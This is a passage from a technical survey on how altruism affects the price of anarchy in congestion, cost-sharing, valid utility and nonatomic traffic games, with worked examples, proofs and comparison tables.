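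Caragiannis and colleagues had shown that the ratio can get arbitrarily close to the same bound without these routes, in games where each player picks just one resource, provided that different players have different resources to choose from.

### Splitting the price of a facility

In a fair cost-sharing game, each facility has a fixed price that its users split equally. An additional user lowers what the others pay, whereas with congestion an additional user would slow the others down. The social cost is the total price of the facilities in use.

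Selfish players can already do badly here. Suppose ten players split the cost of a facility priced at 10 equally while another, priced at 1, stands empty. Each pays 1 and would still pay 1 after switching alone, so no one gains by switching. Their total cost is 10 when it could be 1, a ratio of 10. With n players, the worst ratio is n.

Chen and colleagues prove that altruism raises this to n/(1 − α). Take an equilibrium s, the optimum s\* and a player i who considers switching alone to sᵢ\*. The switch does not lower i's perceived cost. Subtracting α·C(s) from the perceived costs before and after the switch gives

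(1 − α)·Cᵢ(s) ≤ (1 − α)·Cᵢ(sᵢ\*, s₋ᵢ) + α·[C(sᵢ\*, s₋ᵢ) − C(s)].

On the right side, each facility in sᵢ\* that others already use adds at most (1 − α) times its price, because the total price does not rise when one more player joins. An empty facility with price c adds (1 − α)c for the player's own bill and αc for the rise in the total, or c altogether. The right side is therefore at most the total price of the facilities in sᵢ\*, which is at most C(s\*). Adding up the n players gives (1 − α)·C(s) ≤ n·C(s\*). This is a smoothness bound with λ = n and μ = α, so it also covers learners.

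Two facilities are enough to reach the bound. Suppose ten players with α = ½ share a facility that costs 20, while another that costs 1 is unused. Each player pays 2 and has a perceived cost of ½·2 + ½·20 = 11. A player who moves alone pays 1, but the group's total rises to 21 because it now pays for both facilities, so that player's perceived cost is still ½·1 + ½·21 = 11. No player gains by moving, even though the group is paying 20 times the minimum.

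A selfish player would leave at once to save 1, and that one move would start a chain of switches. The second player to leave would cut their bill from 2.22 to 0.50, and the others would soon follow. After the first move, the total would stay at 21 until the last player left, when it would fall to 1.

Fully altruistic players who share the expensive facility will stay there whatever its price, because a player who moves alone adds 1 to the total cost and saves nothing while the others remain.

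| Altruism level α | Worst ratio, linear congestion games | Worst ratio, cost sharing with ten players |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | 10 |
| ¼ | 2.67 | 13.3 |
| ½ | 2.80 | 20 |
| ¾ | 2.91 | 40 |
| 1 | 3.00 | no limit |

When players have different levels of altruism, the bound n/(1 − α) uses the highest level in the group and can be far too pessimistic. With nine selfish players and one fully altruistic player, it gives no finite limit. But in equilibrium each selfish player pays at most the optimal social cost C(s\*), since otherwise he or she would switch. On any facility that the altruist shares with selfish players, the altruist pays no more than one of them does, so the altruist's payments for shared facilities add up to at most 9C(s\*). The facilities that only the altruist uses cost at most C(s\*) together, because otherwise the altruist could lower the total cost by switching away from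 them. The social cost is therefore at most 9 + 9 + 1 = 19 times the optimum. The ratio can be unlimited only if there is an expensive facility that only altruists use.

### The trouble with moving alone

Chen and colleagues explain these results by saying that an altruist "accepts more states of the game as 'stable'". One player's change of strategy can affect many others, so an altruist who would personally gain from it may hold back for their sake. This reluctance can keep a group at a bad outcome, or at a good one that selfish players would abandon, so the best equilibrium improves while the worst one gets worse.

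Altruism removes equilibria as well as adding them. It removed the bad equilibrium in the two-driver game because a driver who moves alone there helps the other driver. In the three-player game and the cost-sharing game, the first player to move alone harms others, so caring about them is a reason not to move. Altruism therefore makes bad outcomes more stable when the first step out of them raises the total cost.

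The reason is clearest when all players are fully altruistic. Milchtaich (2021) points out in *Internalization of Social Cost in Congestion Games* that an outcome is then an equilibrium exactly when no single player can lower the social cost by switching. Although the players all want the same thing, they can still get stuck, because improving the outcome may require two or more of them to switch at once.

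If lone moves are the problem, letting players move in groups should help. In *Bridging the Gap Between Central and Local Decision-Making*, Ferguson, Paccagnan and colleagues (2024) tested this for fully altruistic players. They let any group of up to k players switch together whenever that lowers the social cost, and bounded the worst outcome that no such group can improve by switching. With k = 1 and linear delays, the ratio is 3. In every class of delays they computed, it falls as k grows, and it reaches 1 when all the players can move together. In the three-player game, letting two players switch together is enough to escape the long routes.

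Changing what each player minimises helps less when players still move alone. Ferguson and colleagues note that even the best objective for such players only lowers the price of anarchy for linear delays to about 2.012. They conclude that inefficiency comes from local decision-making as well as from selfish aims.

The definition of equilibrium also assumes that each player judges a switch as if everyone else will stay put. An altruist who expected the others to follow would leave the expensive facility first. The theorems therefore don't cover altruists who can predict each other's responses or talk to each other.

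### Groups with unequal altruism

Few groups share a single altruism level. For linear congestion games in which the levels differ, Chen and colleagues prove a bound that uses only the highest and the lowest level in the group:

(5 + 2·max + 2·min)/(2 − max + 2·min).

The proof uses the same road-by-road count. It assumes that anyone who joins a road is as altruistic as the most altruistic player, and so counts as much harm as possible, and that anyone who leaves a road is as selfish as the least altruistic player, and so counts as little relief as possible. When max and min are equal, the formula becomes (5 + 4α)/(2 + α). When the group contains both selfish and fully altruistic players, it gives 7.

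Bilò (2013), in *On Linear Congestion Games with Altruistic Social Context*, gets a better result by linear programming. He fixes which roads each player uses at the equilibrium and at the optimum, and treats the steepness of each road as an unknown. He then looks for the steepnesses that maximise the cost of the equilibrium, given that the optimum costs 1 and no player gains by switching alone to their optimal route. This is a linear programme because both costs and all the conditions are linear in the steepnesses.

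Every linear programme has a dual, a companion problem whose solutions cap the value of the original. Here the dual has a multiplier for each player, a number θ, and one inequality for each road. If one choice of multipliers and θ satisfies that inequality for all whole numbers x and y, then θ is an upper bound on the price of anarchy. When all players are equally altruistic, this method reproduces the smoothness proof, with each multiplier equal to 1/(1 − μ) and θ equal to λ/(1 − μ).

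With unequal altruism, there is something to gain from choosing how much weight each player's condition gets. Take a group in which some players are selfish and the rest are fully altruistic. A selfish player saves x by leaving a road with x users and pays x + 1 to join one. A fully altruistic player saves the group 2x − 1 by leaving and costs it 2x + 1 by joining. Halving the altruist's numbers does not change any decision, and it gives x − ½ and x + ½. On this scale, anyone who leaves saves at least x − ½, and anyone who joins pays at most x + 1. At an equilibrium, the savings from switching do not exceed the costs, so

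Σₑ x(x − ½) ≤ Σₑ y(x + 1).

For each road it is also true that

4y² − x² + 2·[x(x − ½) − y(x + 1)] = (x − y)(x − y − 1) + 3y(y − 1),

which is never negative for whole numbers. Summing over the roads, the brackets add up to at most zero, so 4·C(s\*) is at least C(s). The ratio is at most 4, where the formula of Chen and colleagues gives 7. Bilò states his bound for equilibria without randomisation, but this argument uses only switches to one fixed route, so averaging extends it to coarse correlated equilibria.

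| Lowest and highest altruism level | Bound of Chen and colleagues | Bound of Bilò |
|---|---|---|
| ½ and ½ | 2.80 | 2.80 |
| 0 and ½ | 4.00 | 3.40 |
| ½ and 1 | 4.00 | 3.33 |
| 0 and 1 | 7.00 | 4.00 |

Bilò found no examples that match his bound when players' levels of altruism differ, so the table does not prove that mixed groups do worse than uniform ones. His bound never exceeds 4, and uniformly altruistic groups can reach 3, so the worst case over all mixtures lies between 3 and 4.

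Bilò also studies players who care about some people more than others. Each player gives every other player a separate weight between 0 (no concern) and 1 (as much concern as for oneself). The price of anarchy is then exactly 17/3, or about 5.67, even if every weight is 0 or 1 and all concern is mutual, as in a network of friends. In his proof, the bad case is a player who cares fully about everyone on the roads they would join and not at all about the people on the roads they would leave. This player counts all the harm a move would do to others but ignores how it would help the people left behind. When players care equally about everyone, the worst ratio is lower, at 3.

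### One game or a whole class

The price of anarchy of a class is set by the worst game in that class, and which game is worst can change with α. In the three-player example, Chen and colleagues choose the delays to suit the altruism level. If the main roads keep their delay of 1.5x while α varies, the ratio does not follow the curve (5 + 4α)/(2 + α). When only outcomes without randomisation are counted, the ratio is 1 for every α below ½, jumps to 2.8 at α = ½ and stays there up to α = 1. Milchtaich observes that no single game could follow the curve. A finite game has finitely many outcomes, so its price of anarchy can only change in jumps.

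The loss in a single game may also be small. In an example from Milchtaich, two players each choose either resource 1 alone or any two of resources 2, 3 and 4. With t users, the delays are t + 9 on resource 1, t + 2.5 on resource 2, and 2t + 1 on each of resources 3 and 4. In the optimum, both players use resource 2, one adds resource 3 and the other adds resource 4. Each has a cost of 7.5, for a total of 15.

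In another outcome, one player uses resource 1 at a cost of 10 and the other uses resources 3 and 4 at a cost of 6. The player on resource 1 could save 1.5 by switching to resources 2 and 3, but this would raise the other player's cost by 2. Only a player with α below 0.75 would switch, so higher altruism creates a second equilibrium. Its total cost is 16, which gives a ratio of 16/15, about 7% above the optimum.

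Altruism can create a bad equilibrium without pushing anyone into it. Milchtaich distinguishes between comparing any two equilibria at different altruism levels and following one equilibrium as the level gradually changes. In the three-player game with main roads of delay 1.5x, selfish players take their short routes. If they slowly become altruistic, they stay there, because switching would hurt both themselves and the others. Altruists can get stuck on the long routes if they start there, perhaps out of habit or because the short routes were once closed. If their altruism level then fell from 0.6 to 0.4, one of them would switch to the short route and the others would follow.

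Equilibria close to the worst case can be quite stable, because a small change removes the players' indifference that makes the exact worst cases look unstable. If α is 0.6 in the same three-player game, a player who switches alone saves 0.5 but counts the harm to others as 0.6, so each player strictly prefers to stay. The ratio is still 2.8, close to the theoretical maximum of 2.85 at that altruism level.

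These results don't show how often real groups of altruists get stuck in bad outcomes. Chen and colleagues know of no systematic real-world study, and they think one would be hard to do because it would involve so many variables. They also say that apparently altruistic behaviour, such as care for the environment, often seems to benefit society.

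## In which games is altruism harmless or helpful?

Altruism does not raise the price of anarchy in every game. In valid utility games, which model investments such as shops or depots, the price of anarchy is at most 2 whether the players are selfish, altruistic or a mixture. In congestion games where everyone picks one resource from the same list, the worst equilibrium in which no one randomises gets closer to the optimum as altruism rises, and fully altruistic players reach the optimum.

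### Games that pay players for what they add

Adrian Vetta defined valid utility games in 2002. Players choose sets of resources and try to maximise a payoff Πᵢ instead of minimising a cost. The social welfare Π(s) depends only on which resources are in use, and a game is valid if it meets these conditions:

- Returns diminish. Adding a resource to a large collection raises welfare by no more than adding it to a smaller collection contained in the large one.
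- Each player's payoff is at least the player's contribution, which is the welfare with the player minus the welfare if the player withdrew.
- The payoffs add up to at most the social welfare.

The bound of 2 also requires that extra resources never lower welfare. The price of anarchy is now the best possible welfare divided by the welfare of the worst equilibrium, so a value of 1 still means that every equilibrium is optimal.

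Facility location is the standard example. Suppose that firms choose where to open depots, and that a customer values a delivery at 10. Firm A can deliver for 2 and firm B for 5. Firm A wins the customer by charging just under 5, because B cannot match that without a loss. A's profit of 3 equals its contribution to welfare, since welfare is 10 − 2 = 8 with A and 10 − 5 = 5 without it. Firm B earns nothing and adds nothing to welfare, and the customer keeps the remaining 5. A third depot that delivers for 1 would add 4 to welfare if only B were open, but only 1 if A were open too.

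Chen and colleagues prove that the bound stays at 2 for every list of altruism levels between 0 and 1. An altruistic player maximises (1 − αᵢ)·Πᵢ + αᵢ·Π. At an equilibrium s, switching to the optimal choice sᵢ\* does not raise this quantity, and rearranging gives

Πᵢ(s) ≥ (1 − αᵢ)·Πᵢ(sᵢ\*, s₋ᵢ) + αᵢ·[Π(sᵢ\*, s₋ᵢ) − Π(s) + Πᵢ(s)].

Let Gᵢ be the welfare that sᵢ\* would add to what the other players are already doing. The payoff Πᵢ(sᵢ\*, s₋ᵢ) is at least Gᵢ, because a player earns at least their contribution. The square bracket is also at least Gᵢ, because Πᵢ(s) is at least the welfare that would be lost if player i withdrew from s. Their weighted average is therefore at least Gᵢ whatever the value of αᵢ, so Πᵢ(s) ≥ Gᵢ.

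Now start from the equilibrium and let the players add their optimal resources one after another, without giving up anything. Each addition is worth at most Gᵢ, because it joins a larger collection than the one used to define Gᵢ. At the end all the resources of s\* are in use, so welfare has risen from Π(s) to at least Π(s\*). The Gᵢ therefore add up to at least Π(s\*) − Π(s), and

Π(s) ≥ Σᵢ Πᵢ(s) ≥ Σᵢ Gᵢ ≥ Π(s\*) − Π(s).

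So the equilibrium has at least half the optimal welfare. This is a smoothness argument with λ = μ = 1, which gives a bound of (1 + μ)/λ = 2 for payoffs. Because it is a smoothness argument, it also covers coarse correlated equilibria and no-regret learners. The argument fails if opening a depot costs money, because the extra depots could then lower welfare.

The averaging step works only if αᵢ is between 0 and 1. When payoffs equal contributions exactly, as in the depot example, altruism levels make no difference. Rahn and Schäfer point out that the bound then holds even if players want to hurt society.

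### Why altruism doesn't lower the bound

Chen and colleagues use a two-player example to show that the worst case is no better when players are altruistic. The players can be thought of as vendors and the resources as two street corners, North and South, each worth 1 to society if at least one vendor is there. Vendor A can go to either corner and always earns 1. Vendor B can go to North or stay at home, and earns 1 only if B is at North and A is not.

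If A is at North and B is at home, total welfare is 1. The optimum is 2, with A at South and B at North. If A moves alone, A's payoff and total welfare both stay at 1. If B moves alone, B still earns 0 and total welfare is still 1. Neither player has a reason to move at any altruism level, so the ratio is 2.

The vendors' indifference in this example isn't essential. Suppose North is worth 1.1 and B can take a spot at the station worth 0.1 instead of staying at home. When A is at North and B is at the station, either vendor who moves alone lowers both their own payoff and the total. Selfish and altruistic vendors therefore both strictly prefer to stay, even though welfare is 1.2 and 2.1 is possible.

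The constant bound applies to the class of games as a whole, so altruism can still help in a particular game. If B's only option is North, a selfish A also stays at North for a payoff of 1.1 and leaves South empty. Moving to South would lower A's payoff by 0.1 and raise welfare from 1.1 to 2.1, so A moves once α exceeds 1/11. Altruism helps here because A can fix the problem alone.

### Picking one resource from a common list

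In a symmetric single-resource game, every player picks one resource from the same list, as when computing jobs choose between machines. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that if delays are linear and all players have the same altruism level α, the price of anarchy for equilibria without randomisation is 4/(3 + α). It falls from 4/3 for selfish players (α = 0) to 1 for full altruists (α = 1).

A variant of the two-driver game reaches this ratio. The shortcut still takes half an hour per driver, but the highway now takes 1¼ hours. The drivers' total time is 2 hours if both take the shortcut and 1¾ hours if they split up. A driver who leaves the shortcut loses 15 minutes and saves the other driver 30. At α = ½, the driver counts those 30 minutes as 15, so both staying on the shortcut is an equilibrium, and the ratio is 8/7. In general, a highway of 1 + α/2 hours gives a ratio of 4/(3 + α).

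Altruism can still help when players care somewhat more about others than about themselves. Bilò and Vinci (2024), in *Enhancing the Efficiency of Altruism and Taxes in Affine Congestion Games*, note that the price of anarchy is lower than with selfish players as long as the weight on other people's costs is below 0.7, on the scale where ½ means α = 1.

The ratio also improves when some players are fully altruistic and the rest are selfish. Chen and colleagues prove that it is at most (4 − 2f)/(3 − f), where f is the fraction of altruists. Their proof relies on a lemma that some optimum has at least as many players as the equilibrium on every resource that an altruist uses.

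Suppose an altruist uses resource e, and e has more users in the equilibrium than in the optimum. Some other resource e′ must then have fewer. The altruist doesn't move from e to e′, so one more user on e′ would add at least as much to the total cost as one fewer on e would save. With linear delays and many others, each extra user of a resource adds at least as much to the total cost as the one before. In the optimum, e is emptier and e′ is fuller, so moving a player from e′ to e cannot raise the total cost. This move gives another optimum, and it can be repeated until e has as many users as in the equilibrium. If all players are altruists, the same argument applies to every resource, so some optimum has at least as many users on each resource as the equilibrium does. Since the number of players is the same in both, the equilibrium is itself optimal.

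In a mixed group, the resources that altruists use are no slower than in that optimum. On the remaining resources, which only selfish players use, the loss is at most the usual factor of 4/3. Chen and colleagues also bound the share of the total cost that falls on those resources. A selfish player there could switch to an altruist's resource, where one extra user at most doubles a linear delay, so the selfish player's delay is at most twice the altruist's. Combining these limits gives a bound of (4 − 2f)/(3 − f).

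A bound on equilibria is meaningless for a game that has none. In *Altruism in Atomic Congestion Games*, Hoefer and Skopalik (2008) found symmetric games of full altruists and egoists, with each player choosing one resource, that have no equilibrium unless players randomise. They also proved that games with linear delays always have such an equilibrium. These games have a potential function, a quantity that falls whenever a player makes a move they prefer, so players who keep improving one at a time must eventually reach an equilibrium.

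### When altruists choose at random

These gains depend on players not randomising. When m players choose uniformly at random among m identical links, with the delay on each link equal to its number of users, they are at equilibrium at every altruism level, and their expected cost is 2 − 1/m times the optimum. A player expects (m − 1)/m other players on any link, so their own expected delay is 2 − 1/m and they add an expected (m − 1)/m to the delays of others. Both amounts are the same on every link, so a player has no reason to switch, however much weight they give to others' delays.

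| Altruism level α, or fraction f of full altruists | Everyone at level α, no randomising | Fraction f fully altruistic, no randomising | Ten players choosing among ten links at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.90 |
| ¼ | 1.23 | 1.27 | 1.90 |
| ½ | 1.14 | 1.20 | 1.90 |
| ¾ | 1.07 | 1.11 | 1.90 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.90 |

The ratios in the third column are for one particular equilibrium, while those in the first two are worst cases or upper bounds for their class.

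The gap is widest for full altruists, who all want to spread evenly over the links but don't know which link the others will leave free.

Low regret does not rule out such play, and the ratio approaches 2 as the number of links grows. The general bound for linear congestion games still applies, so the worst case for fully altruistic learners is between 2 and 3. Actual learners may well do better. With two players and two links, if one player is slightly more likely to choose link 1, link 2 becomes the better choice for the other player and for the group. If the other player then favours link 2, link 1 becomes more attractive to the first, so learners who respond to each other's habits would tend to move towards different links.

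### What separates these games from the harmful ones

Chen and colleagues ended their paper by asking what makes valid utility games immune to altruism. Rahn and Schäfer proved part of the answer for games in which each player's cost is at most the amount their presence adds to the social cost. If each player's cost is set to that full amount, the robust price of anarchy of the resulting game is an upper bound on that of the original game with any altruism levels between 0 and 1.

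For valid utility games, the matching change is to set every player's payoff equal to their contribution. The result is another valid utility game, so the ceiling is 2, as it is for selfish players. In a linear congestion game where every delay equals the number of users, a player who joins a road with x users has a delay of x + 1 but adds 2x + 1 to the total. Rahn and Schäfer calculate a ceiling of 17/3 when players are charged the full amount they add, well above the 5/2 for selfish players, so altruism could do harm in these games. Fair cost-sharing games don't meet the condition, because a player who joins a facility that others already use pays a share of its price but adds nothing to the total.

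Their method also covers scheduling games in which each job is a player that chooses a machine and cares about particular other jobs. The social cost is the sum of completion times weighted by each job's importance, and each machine runs its jobs in order of length divided by importance. The bound on the price of anarchy is 4, the same as for selfish players, provided that no job is less important than one that runs before it on the same machine.

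Without this condition, players can care about jobs that the social cost ignores. Suppose there are ten identical machines, ten important jobs and ninety jobs of zero importance, all one hour long. The important jobs are all on one machine, and the others fill the remaining nine, ten to a machine. A player who moved an important job would have it run first on its new machine and save at most nine hours, but would delay ten unimportant jobs by an hour each. If the player cares about those jobs as much as their own, they won't move it, and the social cost is 55 when it could be 10.

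The upper bounds are theorems. One interpretation of them is that altruism hurts because a player's own cost is smaller than the amount they add to the total cost. This cannot be the whole explanation, because in single-resource games players also have a cost of x + 1 while adding 2x + 1, and there altruism improves the equilibria.

The other part of the explanation is that players move alone. Full altruists stop when no single switch lowers the total cost, so Chen and colleagues compare their price of anarchy to the gap between a local and a global optimum in a search problem. When each player picks one resource from a common list and marginal costs rise, every local optimum is global. The earlier examples break these conditions. Single-resource games reach the rising bound when players have different lists. Altruism can fail in cost sharing even with two facilities on a common list, because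 later users add nothing to the total, so marginal costs don't rise.

*Tight Inefficiency Bounds for Perception-Parameterized Affine Congestion Games* (2017) shows that altruism never raises the price of anarchy in symmetric games on series-parallel networks, which are built by joining roads end to end or side by side. No general test is known for whether altruism harms or helps a given game.

In *Comparative statics of altruism and spite* (2012), Milchtaich proves that raising altruism can lower the social payoff only if the equilibria involved are unstable. In symmetric games, if players gradually put more weight on each other's payoffs, a stable outcome stays as good as before or improves. This fits the three-player game, where selfish players who slowly become altruistic stay on the short routes.

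Bilò and Vinci offer indirect evidence that altruists get stuck because they worry about people who would also be better off moving. In their model, someone announces an optimal choice for each player, and an altruist counts only the harm that others would suffer if they followed the announcement. In the three-player game at α = ½, a player on the long route has a delay of 7 and would add 4 to the delays of the other two if they were on their short routes. Switching alone cuts the player's delay to 6.5 and causes no such harm, so the player switches.

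On the α scale, their bound for linear congestion games is (5 − 2α)/(2 + α), which falls from 2.5 to 1 instead of rising to 3. It applies to equilibria without randomisation and requires someone to find the optimum first. If the announced outcome costs up to ξ times the optimum, the bound is multiplied by ξ.

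## What happens when only some of the traffic is altruistic?

In nonatomic traffic, total travel time is the lowest possible if every driver is fully altruistic, but if only some are, it can be higher than if everyone were selfish. *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Brown, 2020) gives an example with three roads in which making half the drivers altruistic raises total travel time by 50%.

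Brown has self-driving cars in mind. A company could program its fleet to take other people's delays into account, but it could not program the human drivers on the same roads. Road tolls can have the same effect as altruism, and they produce a similar mixture of drivers when some ignore them.

### Measuring the harm

Suppose a fraction r of the traffic is selfish and takes the route with the least delay. The rest is fully altruistic (α = 1) and takes the route with the least marginal cost. All drivers have the same origin and destination, but the two groups may have access to different roads.

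The price of anarchy does not reveal whether the altruists made things better or worse. Brown and Marden (2019), in *Can Taxes Improve Congestion on All Networks?*, introduced a different ratio to study tolls, and Brown applies it to altruism. The perversity index of a class of games is the worst-case value of

(total delay with some altruists) / (total delay when the same traffic is all selfish).

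In the all-selfish case, the former altruists keep the same set of allowed roads. An index of 1 means that altruists never do harm. The index cannot exceed the price of anarchy of the mixed traffic, because the all-selfish total is at least as large as the optimum.

### Three roads

In Brown's example with linear delays, the total traffic is 1 and half of it is selfish. The other half may not use road C.

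| Road | Delay in hours | Traffic if all are selfish | Traffic with altruists |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | ½ (altruists) |
| B | 2x | ½ | ½ (selfish) |
| C (selfish half only) | 1 | ½ | 0 |

If everyone is selfish, the half of the traffic that may not use C takes B, where the delay is 2·½ = 1 hour. The other half uses C, where the delay is also 1 hour. The total delay is 1, the lowest possible under these access rules.

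Now the half of the traffic on road B becomes altruistic. The marginal cost of B is 4x, which at x = ½ is 2, the same as the marginal cost of A, so the altruists are willing to move to A. As they leave, B becomes faster than C, and selfish drivers move from C to B until B is as full as before. The selfish half then spends an hour on B and the altruistic half spends two hours on A, for a total of 1.5. The altruists' travel time has doubled, and the selfish drivers have saved no time because C also took them an hour.

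The altruists are indifferent between A and B here, so the original arrangement is still an equilibrium. Changing A's time slightly, to 1.9 hours, removes the tie. The altruists then leave B in every equilibrium, and the total is 1.45. Both figures exceed 4/3, the price of anarchy for selfish drivers with linear delays.

### How the harm depends on the mixture

Brown's general result covers series-parallel networks (roads joined end to end or side by side). It uses a measure of steepness, g, which is the largest ratio of marginal cost to delay on any road. Linear delays have g = 2, and polynomial delays of degree p have g = p + 1. The perversity index is then

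The value is 1 + r(g − 1) if r is at most ½, and 1 + (1 − r)(g − 1) if r is at least ½.

It is highest for an even split, at (1 + g)/2. Three roads are enough to reach this value for any r and g.

Brown concludes that the harm from any mixture of selfish and altruistic traffic can exceed the price of anarchy for purely selfish traffic, but this is true only if delays can be arbitrarily steep. For linear delays, the formula exceeds the purely selfish value of 4/3 only when r is between ⅓ and ⅔.

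| Degree of delays | Price of anarchy, all selfish | Brown's formula at r = ½ | Selfish shares for which the formula is higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.33 | 1.5 | 33% to 67% |
| 2 | 1.63 | 2 | 31% to 69% |
| 4 | 2.15 | 3 | 29% to 71% |
| 100 | 18.3 | 51 | 17% to 83% |

Transport researchers often use polynomials of degree 4 to model delays on real roads. The range widens so slowly with degree that even at degree 100 it excludes groups in which fewer than 17% of drivers are selfish.

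### The proof and its weak step

The proof starts from a lemma in *Uncertainty in Multi-Commodity Routing Networks* (Sekar, Zheng and colleagues, 2017), which studies drivers who misjudge congestion. A driver who counts the congestion part of a linear delay ax + b twice perceives 2ax + b, which is the marginal cost, and so behaves exactly like an altruist. Sekar and colleagues prove that on series-parallel networks such drivers never make things worse for drivers who judge delays correctly. In Brown's setting, this means that selfish drivers are never worse off when others become altruists, so any harm falls on the altruists.

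Let D be everyone's delay when all traffic is selfish. The total cost is then also D, because the total traffic is 1. Brown derives two upper bounds on the total cost with altruists, and the smaller one gives the formula.

The first bound comes from limiting the altruists' own delays. An altruist's delay is at most the marginal cost of their route, which is at most the marginal cost of any other permitted route. At least one permitted route still has a delay of at most D, so its marginal cost is at most gD. Each altruist's delay is therefore at most gD and each selfish driver's is at most D, so the total delay is at most rD + (1 − r)gD.

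The second bound limits how much the total delay can rise when drivers switch routes. Because delays are convex, the total rises by at most the marginal cost of the drivers' new routes minus that of their old ones, both measured in the new traffic. For altruists this difference is zero or negative, since they choose the lowest marginal cost. If selfish drivers now have a delay of D′, their new routes have a marginal cost of at most gD′. Their old routes have a marginal cost of at least D′, because those routes are now no faster than the new ones. Each selfish driver therefore adds at most (g − 1)D′, and D′ is at most D, so the total is at most D + r(g − 1)D.

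The weak step is assuming a single delay D. Brown lets the two groups have different sets of routes, so their delays can differ even when everyone is selfish. Suppose a trip has two legs, each with a main road of delay 3x and a bypass that takes no time. Two direct roads avoid both legs, one taking 1 hour and the other 4. Selfish drivers, who make up two thirds of the traffic, can take the 1-hour road, or the main road on one leg and the bypass on the other. Altruists can take both main roads or the 4-hour road.

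If everyone is selfish, the third of drivers who later become altruistic take both main roads, which takes them 2 hours in all, and the others take the 1-hour road. The total travel time is 4/3. Once that third is altruistic, there is an equilibrium in which they take the 4-hour road and the selfish drivers split equally between the main roads, taking 1 hour each. The total is then 2, which is 1.5 times as much, whereas the highest ratio possible under Brown's formula at r = ⅔ is 4/3. Adding more legs in the same way gives a ratio of 1.5 for selfish shares of ¾, ⅘ and so on. The harm therefore need not fade as altruists become rarer when rules restrict which roads drivers may combine.

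### Cars that are only partly altruistic

A designer who does not know how many cars will join the fleet can have them put less weight on other people's delays. In *The Tradeoff Between Altruism and Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, Hill and Brown calculate the weight α that best balances two risks. One is the harm when half the traffic uses α and the rest is selfish, which they put at a ratio of 1 + αp/2 for delays of degree p. The other is the inefficiency that remains when all traffic uses α. The first ratio rises with α and the second falls, so the best compromise is the α at which they are equal.

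For linear delays, the two ratios are equal, at about 1.14, when α ≈ 0.29. For polynomial delays of degree 4, they are equal at about 1.43 when α ≈ 0.22, compared with 2.15 for purely selfish traffic and 3 for an even mixture of selfish drivers and full altruists. The calculation relies on the same single delay D, and even then no positive α removes the risk of harm when altruists cannot use some roads.

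Sekar and colleagues give a weaker guarantee for any network with linear delays. If all altruism levels lie between l and h, where 0 ≤ l ≤ h ≤ 1, the price of anarchy is at most 4/(4(1 + l) − (1 + h)²). So if some drivers are selfish and the rest have an altruism level of 0.29, the total delay at equilibrium is at most about 1.71 times the optimum. If selfish drivers share the roads with full altruists, the denominator is zero and the bound gives no guarantee.

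### When everyone may use every road

The three-road example depends on the rule that keeps altruists off road C. If they may use it, they move to it instead of A, everyone's trip takes an hour, and the total is 1 again. If three quarters of the traffic is altruistic, the total falls to 0.875, which is the optimum.

Brown and Marden prove that altruists never raise the total delay on parallel roads that are open to everyone. When selfish drivers use one road and altruists use another, the selfish drivers' road has the lower delay and the altruists' road has the lower marginal cost, because otherwise drivers would switch. If an altruist becomes selfish, traffic shifts towards roads with higher marginal costs, so the total delay rises or stays the same. The result covers any mixture of altruism levels from 0 to 1, and trips made up of several sets of parallel roads in sequence.

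Sekar and colleagues extend the guarantee to linear delays on networks in which each route has at least one road that no other route uses, and to two such networks in sequence. Their result covers both partial and full altruists, as long as all the altruists are equally altruistic and everyone else is selfish.

In *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*, Hill and Brown (2024) claim more broadly that on every series-parallel network, raising the share of full altruists never raises the total delay if both groups may use every route. They also show that altruists can do harm when the groups have access to different routes, as in the three-road network, or when both have the same routes but one route is closed to everybody.

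That network has two legs, each with one road of delay x and one of delay 1, plus a direct road that takes 3 hours. Two units of traffic travel through it, and nobody may combine the two roads of delay 1. If everyone is selfish, each driver takes one road of each kind and travels for 2 hours, for a total of 4. If one unit becomes altruistic, the selfish unit takes the x road on both legs and still needs 2 hours. Every two-leg route open to the altruists then has a marginal cost of at least 3, so they take the direct road, and the total rises to 5. If the altruists were allowed to combine the two roads of delay 1, they would do so and the total would be 4.

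### A gap in the series-parallel result

Hill and Brown's broader claim is slightly too strong. A network of the same shape, with every route open to everyone, is a counterexample. It carries 18 units of traffic, and the last column shows the case where one of them is altruistic.

| Road | Delay | Traffic if all are selfish | Traffic with one altruistic unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First leg, road 1 | x | 7.8 | 8 |
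| First leg, road 2 | x + 7 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Second leg, road 1 | x | 8.6 | 8 |
| Second leg, road 2 | 16 | 0 | 1 |
| Direct road | x + 7 | 9.4 | 9 |
| **Total delay** | | **295.2** | **296** |

If everyone is selfish, each trip takes 16.4 hours. In the mixed case, the altruists take road 2 on both legs, with a marginal cost of 9 + 16 = 25. The direct road also has a marginal cost of 7 + 2·9 = 25, so they have no reason to switch. Their trips take 24 hours each, and the selfish drivers' trips take 16. Compared with the all-selfish case, the selfish drivers save a total of 6.8 hours and the altruists lose a total of 7.6.

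The altruists make the two-leg trip faster by avoiding road 1 on the second leg. This attracts selfish drivers from the direct road, who then crowd the first leg. Marginal cost does not include this reaction. The proof by Hill and Brown assumes that if a road on the second leg gets busier, some road on the first leg does too. But when the altruists here turn selfish, road 1 on the second leg gains traffic from the slow road beside it, while both roads on the first leg lose traffic.

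The extra delay in this example is less than 0.3%. How large it can become on such networks seems to be an open question.

Larger losses are possible on networks that are not series-parallel, even when every route is open. *How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?* (Cheng and Jiang, 2026) recounts that these are the networks on which Braess's paradox, in which adding a road makes everyone's trip longer, can occur. Brown and Marden use such a network to obtain the same increase from 4 to 5 as in the closed-route example. They also prove that if drivers differ enough in how they respond to tolls, any toll rule that uses only each road's own delay function and lowers the price of anarchy must raise total delay on some network.

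| Network | Who may use what | Can full altruists raise the total? |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel roads, or sets of them in sequence | Everyone, every route | No |
| Each route has a road of its own, linear delays | Everyone, every route | No |
| Other series-parallel networks | Everyone, every route | Yes, by 0.3% in the example |
| Series-parallel | One route closed to everyone | Yes, by 25% in the example |
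| Braess network | Everyone, every route | Yes, by 25% in the example |
| Parallel roads, linear delays | One road closed to altruists | Yes, by 50% in the example |

Unequal access is therefore enough to cause large losses on the simplest networks. When access is equal, whether altruists can do harm depends on the shape of the network.

### Cooperating with defectors

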